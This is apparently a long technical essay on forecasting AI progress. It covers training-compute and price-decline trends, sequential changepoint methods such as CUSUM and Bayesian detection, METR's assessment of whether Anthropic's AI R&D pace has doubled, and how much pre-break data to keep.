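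Models released after May 2024 give a fairer test. The one with the most training compute in Epoch AI's 2025 table is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Projecting over the 19 months from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4 gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 3.3-fold growth a year, 4.8 × 10²⁶ at 4.2-fold and 7.0 × 10²⁶ at 5.3-fold. The middle rate, from the change-of-slope fit without the AlphaGo systems, comes closest. But this one outcome is weak evidence for choosing among the rates, because all three projections are within a factor of 1.5 of Grok 4's compute, which is itself an estimate.

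Epoch's regression on all 428 notable models up to September 2025 gives training compute growth of 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 5.2. The headline of the same analysis gives 4.4-fold, a difference that compounds to about 22% over three years, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different sample. In May 2024, the figure for notable models was 4.1-fold, with an interval from 3.7 to 4.6. The rise to 4.7 is weak evidence of acceleration, since the intervals overlap and Epoch has revised some of the old values.

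### What a price trend keeps fixed

Computing per dollar has grown much more slowly than the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Published estimates of how fast the price of using AI is falling range from 7% to a factor of 900 a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what each analyst holds constant.

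The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens for an answer, so the answer costs one cent. A new reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 4,000 tokens, so the same answer costs 0.8 cents. The cost of the answer has fallen by only 20%, although the token price has fallen by 80%.

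Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market and cited a 2026 Epoch estimate by Emberson and Roodman of the cost of completing tasks.

| What stays fixed | Source | Yearly fall in price |
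|---|---|---|
| The model, priced per token | Zhu | 1.07-fold |
| Average capability, priced per token | Zhu | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| A benchmark score, cheapest token | Epoch AI | 50-fold at the median (9 to 900) |
| A benchmark score, cheapest full run | Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| A level of performance, cheapest way to complete a task | Emberson and Roodman | about 13-fold |

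These rates lead to very different budgets. Work that costs $1,000 today would cost 40 cents in two years if prices fall 50-fold a year, between $10 and $40 at the rates of Gundlach and colleagues, and about $360 at Zhu's 1.7-fold. The $360 figure suits someone who buys from across the market, and the others suit someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. The estimates also cover different periods.

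### The cheapest token at a given score

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series of lowest prices with at least four points. Across six benchmarks, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch dropped data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold, which Epoch took as a sign that price declines had recently accelerated.

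Such a rate can be based on little data, as it is for the steepest series. That series tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Date | Dollars per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 6.00 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 2.19 | 61% |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 0.12 | 53% |

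A line fitted to the four log prices falls by 6.8 a year, which is about a 900-fold drop in price. A line fitted to only the first three falls by 3.4 a year, a 31-fold drop. The last price, Phi 4's, therefore accounts for most of the rate, and Phi 4 qualified only because its score exactly matched GPT-4o's. Epoch puts the standard error of these scores at about three percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next cheaper models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the fitted decline would have been about 150-fold a year.

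Noise also affects a series of lowest prices unevenly. The series can never rise, so once a cheap model qualifies through a lucky score, later models must be cheaper still to count. Developers may also tune models to a benchmark, so a cheap model can match an older model's score but not its general ability. Epoch mentions this risk and says the practice seems to have become more common since 2024.

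The median price decline of 200-fold per year comes from short series of this kind. That rate cannot last long, because three years of it would reduce a price of $7.50 per million tokens to about one ten-thousandth of a cent. Epoch says it is less clear that the fastest declines will persist.

### The cost of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark, so their figures include the long outputs of reasoning models. They fitted

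log(cost) = β₀ + β₁·log(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

where s is the benchmark score as a fraction and t is time. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log cost of reaching the same score. Because one equation covers all scores, every model in the sample helps to estimate the trend, and a single model that just reaches a threshold matters less. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices from 93 models.

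Among models that offered the best available combination of price and score, costs fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Across all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are far below Epoch's because they count the tokens used, have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and cover a later period, April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch's analysis covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, so it includes earlier price cuts.

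Token use is probably not the main reason. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its analysis, and when it compared token prices with the full cost of an evaluation, the largest gap between the two trends was 400-fold versus 200-fold a year. The later period doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because Epoch's own rates rose when it dropped the data from before 2024. The larger sample and the different fitting method are therefore likely causes, but no one has separated their effects.

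The rate of decline also depends on the score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond results, the cost of reaching the highest group fell 31-fold a year and the cost of reaching the lowest only 1.7-fold. They suggest that different technical or economic forces affect stronger models. Another possible reason is that only an expensive flagship model can reach a new top score at first, so the price of that score has further to fall. A forecaster who applies the rate for a newly reached score to an old one could overestimate the decline many times over.

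Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because frontier models became larger and wrote longer answers. The price of reaching a fixed score can fall at the same time because that score falls further behind the frontier each year. For GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run. A user who always wants the best model should expect to pay more each year, even if the price of last year's performance falls sharply.

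### A price index for the whole market

Zhu used 21,024 list prices and a capability score, θ, that he estimated for each model from benchmark results. The simplest index tracks each model's price from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by only 7% a year (0.07 in natural logs), because providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Most improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker ones they replaced.

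To capture that improvement, Zhu estimated what buyers pay for capability:

log(price) = α + β·θ + δₜ

The term δₜ is different for each month and shows how prices change at constant capability. Zhu fitted the equation to 13 months at a time, moved the window forward by one month, and joined the last monthly changes into an index. Each change has two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

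Over the whole period the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, while the gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%. The table shows how that result depends on other choices.

| Choice | Yearly fall in logs (95% interval) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 1.7 |
| Start one month later | 0.43 (0.06 to 0.78) | 1.5 |
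| End one month later | 0.73 (0.31 to 1.12) | 2.1 |
| Treat the capability scores as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 2.4 |
| Treat them as exact, without six suspect benchmarks | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 1.5 |

The start date matters because the decline came in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the interval for those months is wide. A smooth yearly rate describes such a series poorly, and Zhu says it supports no forecast of later months.

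The effect of the end date has a different cause, a change in the source of the prices. Zhu took the prices for August 2026 from live web pages and all earlier ones from archived copies. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Almost all of the apparent drop in August came from the change of source. The first version of the paper included that month and reported a decline of 0.73 a year, which Zhu corrected in November 2026.

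The last row of the table is relevant to Lewis's objection to capability scales. Zhu found signs that test questions from six benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Excluding those benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998) but cut the estimated price decline by more than half, because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than those in the other studies. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest token price fell 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3-fold. But for 56 models with usage records in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year with all models weighted equally and 21-fold with models weighted by tokens used. This small sample covers one marketplace and one year, so it cannot establish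 the rate for the whole market, but it suggests that an unweighted index can understate the decline in what users pay.

### The price of a completed task

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The direction of the trend depended on the length of the rolling window.

| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in logs (95% interval) |
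|---|---|---|
| 7-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) |
| 13-month window | March to July 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) |
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) |

Taken at face value, one method shows the price of a task more than doubling in a year, and another shows it falling by almost 40%. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not establish a rise or a fall. The sign changes partly because the estimates cover different periods. A rolling window gives no result until it is full, so the longer window starts six months later and covers only four monthly changes. The actual fall over those four months was about 0.16 in logs, and converting it to an annual rate multiplies it by three.

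The number of tokens per task is a more basic problem. Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied the counts, measured them only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month. If a provider changed how many tokens a model used while it was on sale, the index would not reflect the change. Two-thirds of the observations depend on these backdated counts. Zhu has since withdrawn the result for task prices reported in an earlier version of the paper.

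These results do not refute Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall, because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study. Zhu proposes measuring token use every month. Until someone does, a forecaster can extend a trend in token prices with some confidence about what it measures, but must separately assume how many tokens future models will use to convert it into a trend in task prices.

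## Watching for a new change as data arrive

The break tests described so far are run once, on a finished series. But a forecaster who uses a trend model gets a new score every few weeks, and the trend might have changed since the last one. Each rerun of the test after a release adds another chance of a false alarm. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how these chances add up when an analyst tests a growing sample for a change in its average. At the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

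For a slope measured from a fixed date, the probability rises even faster, because each new point changes the estimate more. A stricter threshold helps if the forecaster knows in advance how many tests there will be, but monitoring a trend has no planned end. Sequential methods therefore set the threshold to meet a different target, usually an average time between false alarms.

### CUSUM

The oldest of these methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for checking the quality of factory output. It adds up the distances between new values and the old trend, so several moderate surprises in the same direction count for as much as one large one. To detect an increase, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

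1. Fit the old line to data up to a chosen date, estimate the noise σ, and set the running sum S to zero. Choose δ, the smallest lasting shift worth detecting, in units of σ.
2. When a new score arrives, calculate its distance above the line, z = (score − line)/σ.
3. Update the sum: S = max(0, S + z − δ/2).
4. Report a change if S exceeds the threshold h. Otherwise wait for the next score.

Subtracting δ/2 makes the sum drift downwards while the old trend holds and upwards once scores have risen by δ. Resetting the sum at zero prevents it from building up a negative balance during a long quiet period, which would delay the alarm after a real change. When the alarm comes, the release after the last zero is the estimated start of the change. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect a slowdown.

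With δ = 1, S is also the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores since the last reset are with and without the shift. A threshold of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, therefore requires the scores to be at least 100 times as probable with the shift as without it. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that such a threshold gives an average of at least 100 observations between false alarms. For δ = 1 and normal noise, the actual average is about 630, and a lasting shift of one σ takes nine to ten releases to detect on average.

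Whether the two newest ECI records trigger an alarm depends on σ. Epoch's prediction interval implied a σ of about 2.9 points. With that σ, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, almost four points above the old line, raises S from zero to 0.8. Claude Fable 5.2, six points above the line, raises S to 2.4, which is a likelihood ratio of about 11 and well short of an alarm. But the 18 records up to June 2026 scatter around their two fitted lines by only 1.2 points, and with that σ, S reaches about 7, which triggers the alarm. The larger σ is safer here because it allows for error in the line itself and because the small residuals come from before Epoch changed its scoring method.

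### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM gives a yes-or-no answer. Ryan Adams and David MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for each possible time since the last break. They call the stretch of data since that break a run. The forecaster keeps a list of possible runs, each with its own starting date, probability and fitted trend, and also chooses H, the probability of a break before any given release. With the steps slightly rearranged, an update works like this:

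1. Multiply the probability of every existing run by 1 − H, and add a new run, starting with the next release, with probability H.
2. Multiply each run's probability by how probable the new score is under that run's trend. The new run has no data yet, so its prediction comes from the prior.
3. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to one.
4. Refit each run's trend with the new score included.

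The table shows both methods applied to seven invented releases. Distances from the old line are in units of σ. For the Bayesian method, H is 1/20, and the prior for the new level after a break is centred on the old line with a standard deviation of 2σ.

| Release | Distance above old line | CUSUM, S | Probability of a break so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 6% |
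| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 81% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 97% |

Before the first release, the probability of a break is 5%. The release's distance of 0.3 is 2.2 times as probable if nothing has changed, because a break could have moved the level almost anywhere, which spreads the probability over a wider range of distances. The probability of a break therefore falls to 2%. By the seventh release the old line predicts badly, and CUSUM passes its threshold of 4.6 at that release. The Bayesian method also shows how uncertain the break's date is, with a 38% probability that the latest break came just before the fourth release, 28% for the fifth and 17% for the third.

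These probabilities depend on H. Lowering H from 1/20 to 1/100 reduces the probability after six releases from 81% to 43%. With the lower H, the probability after seven releases is 84%. No AI series is long enough to show how often trends break, so H is mostly a judgement, and a forecaster should report the result for more than one value.

For a trend whose slope may change, each run needs a fitted line instead of a level, and a prior over the slopes that are plausible after a break. A very wide prior slows detection because it spreads the new run's predictions over growth rates that nobody expects. Heavy-tailed noise can cause false alarms. If the CUSUM assumes normal noise, a single score 5.2σ above the line is enough to set off its alarm, even if the cause is a faulty test.

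### How long detection takes

A change of slope is hard to see at first because the old and new lines start out together. Suppose growth speeds up by Δ points a year and models arrive at intervals of w years. The new trend gains g = Δ·w points on the old one with each release, so the k-th release after the change lies g·k points above the old line, plus noise. For a known old line and normal noise, the average contribution of that release to the log-likelihood ratio is

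(g·k)² / (2σ²)

Adding up the first n releases gives

average evidence = g²/(2σ²) · (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ g²·n³/(6σ²)

Evidence grows with the cube of the number of new points. Setting it equal to ln A, where A is the required likelihood ratio, and solving for n gives the detection delay in releases:

n ≈ (6·σ²·ln A / g²)^(1/3)

The delay is proportional to σ^(2/3), so doubling the noise makes it 1.6 times as long. In calendar time, doubling the change in slope shortens the delay by 37%. Doubling the frequency of releases shortens it by only 21%, because most of the delay is spent waiting for the old and new trend lines to separate.

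Suppose an ECI trend speeds up from 15 to 20 points a year, releases come every six weeks, and detection requires a likelihood ratio of 100. The gap between the old and new trends then grows by g = 5 × 6/52 = 0.58 points per release. At σ = 1.5, the sum of squares 1² + 2² + … + n² over n releases must reach 2 × 2.25 × 4.6/0.333 = 62. Five releases give 55 and six give 91, so detection takes about six releases, or eight months. At σ = 3, the sum must reach 249, which takes about nine releases, or just over a year.

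These are averages, and the evidence varies a lot between cases. It would still be short of the threshold in about three cases out of ten at the sixth release with σ = 1.5, and in about four out of ten at the ninth with σ = 3.

Assuming that the old line is known makes a much larger difference. In practice, the forecaster has estimated that line from a few noisy points, and a slightly steeper line can account for much of the new growth. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for an old line estimated from 13 earlier releases, also six weeks apart, assuming the date of the change is known.

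| Old line | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 6 releases (8 months) | 9 releases (12 months) |
| Estimated from 13 releases | 10 releases (14 months) | 33 releases (almost four years) |

Doubling the noise now more than triples the delay, so the two-thirds rule is a best case. The second row is more realistic for the ECI, because reasoning models have set 13 records in Epoch's fit. The 2024 break limits how much older data could help, but a well-founded prior on the old slope would shorten the wait. Without one, the forecaster must either accept a likelihood ratio below 100 or learn of a moderate acceleration years late.

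Larger changes are easier to find. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, detecting the change would take about three releases at σ = 1.5 and five at σ = 3, according to the known-line calculation.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested whether they could detect an acceleration in synthetic benchmark data. They simulated a series of models in which capabilities suddenly began to improve faster, gave the models scores on benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty, and estimated their capabilities from those scores, as Epoch does for the ECI. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, estimating the date of the break, and counted the acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

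At the baseline level of noise, this procedure detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made the average detection time 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 predicted by the two-thirds rule. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

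The agreement with the rule may be partly luck, because the size of the acceleration made little difference in the simulations. An eightfold speed-up took slightly longer to find than a fourfold one. Under the delay formula, quadrupling the slope instead of doubling it triples the extra slope, which should cut the delay by about half.

The detection rule also differs from CUSUM. It compares two fitted slopes and ignores how uncertain they are, so a steep line through the last few noisy scores can trigger it. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of runs on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the rule caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, at the average false-alarm rate. Its delay of two to three months therefore corresponds to a much weaker standard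 of proof than the delay formula above, which assumed a required factor of 100.

If one monitoring period in five contained a real acceleration, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only 40% of alarms were genuine, even with perfect detection. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better.

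### Anthropic's test for a doubling of pace

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a test of this kind, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

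Anthropic's published estimates rose over the following months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August risk report put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz, and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7-fold.

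On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and includes models that the company has not released. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval lies well above one, which is strong evidence of an acceleration, but the evidence that the ratio exceeds the threshold of two is much weaker. If the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds two is close to even.

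More releases would settle that question only slowly. Because the old pace was about 15 points a year, a 1.8-fold and a twofold acceleration differ by only three points a year. Even if the forecaster knew the 1.8-fold line exactly, reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 would take about eight releases at σ = 1.5 and 13 at σ = 3, according to the delay formula. At one release every six weeks, that is 11 to 18 months.

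The estimate also depends on choices that the interval leaves out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress at the time, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The rising estimates since September are not independent confirmations, because they share most of their data. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came mainly from adding recent internal models.

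METR's staff had evidence beyond the benchmark when they concluded that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private August report. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two.

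#### An alarm based on expected data

On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

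CUSUM and the Bayesian method use only data that have already arrived, so their alarms always come after the change. A rule that also counts expected progress can raise the alarm earlier, which makes sense if acting late would be harmful. But the alarm then depends on a forecast, which may come from the same trend model that the monitoring was supposed to check.

#### Attributing the change to AI

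No test on a series of scores can check the second condition, because such tests do not identify causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is much less certain of its guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and that METR thinks other causes probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

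Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such an effect. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the sense that progress is proportional to the square root of each, then labour must rise by the square of that factor:

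2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much effective labour

Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. The figures are close, but neither is a measurement. Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

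Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

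## Deciding whether to keep, adjust or replace the model

A forecaster who detects a trend break may still forecast better by ignoring it. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017) recounts that in 1996 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson reported breaks in a wide range of US economic series, but modelling the breaks barely improved their forecasts. Ordinary break tests can therefore help a forecaster judge whether a trend has changed, but they don't measure whether modelling the change would improve the forecast.

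### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often a mistake to discard all the data from before a break in the trend. The older data bias the forecast towards the old trend, but they also enlarge the sample, which reduces the variance.

Suppose a series grows by a different amount each quarter, varying independently around an average with standard deviation σ, and that the average rises by Δ at a known date. The forecaster estimates current growth from the v₂ quarters since the break and the last v₁ quarters before it, or v quarters in total. Then

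average squared error of the estimate = (v₁/v)²·Δ² + σ²/v

The first term is the squared bias from the old data, and the second is the variance. For example, a time horizon's growth might rise from 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a quarter, which is close to METR's rates for data since 2019 and since 2024. The series has 12 quarters before the break and four after it. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in doublings a quarter.

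| Data used | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 new quarters | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The 4 new quarters and the last 4 old ones | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| All 16 quarters | 0.40 | 0.45 |

At the lower noise level, the new quarters alone do best. At the higher level they do worst, even though the other two estimates mix two different growth rates. Comparing the errors of the first and last rows gives a simple rule. The full series forecasts better if

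Δ < σ·√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. It is 0.29 at σ = 0.5 and 0.58 at σ = 1, so the break of 0.5 is worth modelling only in the first case. The same rule applies to any extra parameter.

Pesaran and Timmermann prove more generally that the best window reaches further back if the break is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if the noise increased at the break. If the old data were much noisier than the new, it is better to drop them. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is much less certain than those of earlier models, which favours keeping the old horizons, but ECI scores from before 2023 have wide intervals, so they add little.

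In practice the forecaster knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of choosing the window on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. For large breaks, the best methods first estimated the date, then either dropped the older data or picked the window that had recently given the most accurate forecasts. For small breaks, averaging the forecasts from many windows of different lengths worked better than estimating a date. When there was no break, averaging reduced accuracy by only two or three per cent.

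They also tried calculating the ideal share of old data from the estimated date and size of the break. This usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because both estimates were poor. When a large break came after observation 75 of 100, its estimated date was, on average, after observation 62.

One guideline is to use at least two to three times as many data points as the model has unknown parameters, whatever the forecasting method. A straight line therefore needs four to six points, and a quadratic needs six to nine. The ECI line that starts in June 2026 has only three points, so its forecast of 202 for November 2027 deserves little weight.

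### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turn the comparison between full and shortened series into a test. An ordinary break test starts from the hypothesis that nothing changed. Theirs starts from the hypothesis that forecasts with and without the break are equally accurate. For a known break date, the statistic is

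W = (D / standard error of D)²

where D is the difference between the forecasts from the old and new parameters for the date of interest. An ordinary test at the 5% level needs W above 3.84, or a difference of about 2.0 standard errors. Boot and Pick's needs 7.00, or 2.6 standard errors. The threshold is higher because modelling starts to pay only when the true difference exceeds one standard error, so the data must rule out a difference of that size as well as a difference of zero.

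A break's effect on the forecast depends on the forecast date. If the slope rises while the level drops, the old and new trend lines may cross next month. The break would then barely change next month's forecast but greatly change next year's.

If the forecaster has to estimate the break date, the new trend's forecast becomes less accurate and the break must be larger to be worth modelling.

| Position of the break in the series | Smallest difference worth modelling, in standard errors | W needed at the 5% level |
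|---|---|---|
| After 15% of the data | 3.0 | 23.7 |
| Halfway | 2.0 | 16.7 |
| After 85% of the data | 1.2 | 11.4 |

Andrews' standard test for a break at an unknown date requires a test statistic of only 8.85. The requirements are stricter for early breaks partly because the search skips both ends of the series. The search therefore tends to date an early break too late, which discards useful data, and a late break too early, which adds some older data to a short window and can even help.

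These thresholds come from theory for long series, so they are only a guide for AI data. They still help a forecaster decide whether to include the possible second break in the ECI, in October 2025, where the largest F was 3.8. Because that F covers two parameters, the level and the slope, W can be at most twice as large, or 7.6, whatever the forecast date. That is below every threshold in the table, so a forecaster should leave this break out. But the slopes before and after the 2024 break differ by about 12 points a year, several times the standard error, and a forecast that ignored that break would soon be far too low.

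Boot and Pick also tested 130 US economic and financial series, in ten-year windows, for breaks that matter for forecasting. Andrews' test found two to three times as many breaks as theirs did. Forecasts that modelled only the breaks found by Boot and Pick's test had substantially smaller squared errors than forecasts that modelled every break Andrews' test found.

### One high score in METR's series

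METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how the choice of window affects the estimated trend in an AI series. It gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both the old and the new test tasks.

| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, new tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
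| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The window from 2023 is a compromise between the longest window, which includes years when progress was probably slower, and the shortest, which has the fewest models. The doubling time estimated from it fell by 34 days when METR changed the tasks, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the new trend describes a slightly different quantity.

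Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T days, the forecast is

h₀ · 2^(73/T)

METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. METR later measured 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, more than any of the three trends predicted.

| Doubling time | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from 293 minutes | Shortfall from 293 minutes, in doublings |
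|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 414 | 379 | 0.92 |
| 131 days | 471 | 431 | 0.74 |
| 89 days | 566 | 519 | 0.47 |

The second forecast column is the fairer comparison, because METR revised its method between the two measurements. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. METR found that this had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The 719-minute figure comes from the corrected method, but the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the old one. Correcting it to 293 minutes makes the surprise larger. But the penalty had also made the trend too steep, so the doubling times in the table are probably slightly too short.

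The measurements are too uncertain for this surprise to mean much. Starting from the two ends of METR's January interval for Opus 4.5, even the slowest trend gives forecasts from 220 to 943 minutes, a range that includes 719. The result for Opus 4.6 has its own error, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings, compared with 0.54 for Opus 4.5. If the two errors are independent, the measured growth between the models has a standard deviation of

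√(0.54² + 0.95²) = 1.09 doublings

All three shortfalls are smaller than that. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.82 doublings. The new score is then between 1.3 and 1.6 times as probable under the 89-day trend as under the 196-day trend. A forecaster who had considered the two trends equally likely should raise the probability of the faster one from 50% to between about 57% and 61%.

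The estimated level should also move a little. In the Kalman filter example, Opus 4.6 had a weight of 0.18. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.74 doublings by that weight gives an increase of 0.13 doublings, or about 10%, so the forecaster would raise the level from 431 minutes to about 473, not to 719.

Refitting the whole series also changed the trend only modestly. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 123 days (interval 100 to 149) on 20 February, with Opus 4.6 included, according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives about 129 days using data up to April, which include the correction and more models. The change of tasks in January had moved the estimate much more than adding Opus 4.6 did.

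An estimate based on a very short window would have changed far more. For the latest six months alone, akimakimov also estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 260-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold at a doubling time of 129 days.

Opus 4.6's result was therefore no reason to replace the 131-day trend, but it didn't show that this was the right window either. The 89-day forecast is only 37% above the 196-day one after 73 days, but almost five times as high after a year. A forecaster who needs a one-year forecast must choose between the windows on other evidence or combine them.

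### Between keeping and replacing

A forecaster can adjust partially by averaging the forecast from the full series with the forecast from the data since the break. If the true difference between the old and new trends is d standard errors, Boot and Pick show that the best weight on the full-series forecast is

1/(1 + d²)

In the example with 16 quarters and σ = 1, the break of 0.5 is 0.87 standard errors, so the full series gets a weight of 57%. This weighting gives a typical error of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the full series and 0.50 for the new quarters alone. At σ = 0.5, the break is 1.73 standard errors, so the full series gets a weight of 25% and the typical error is 0.23.

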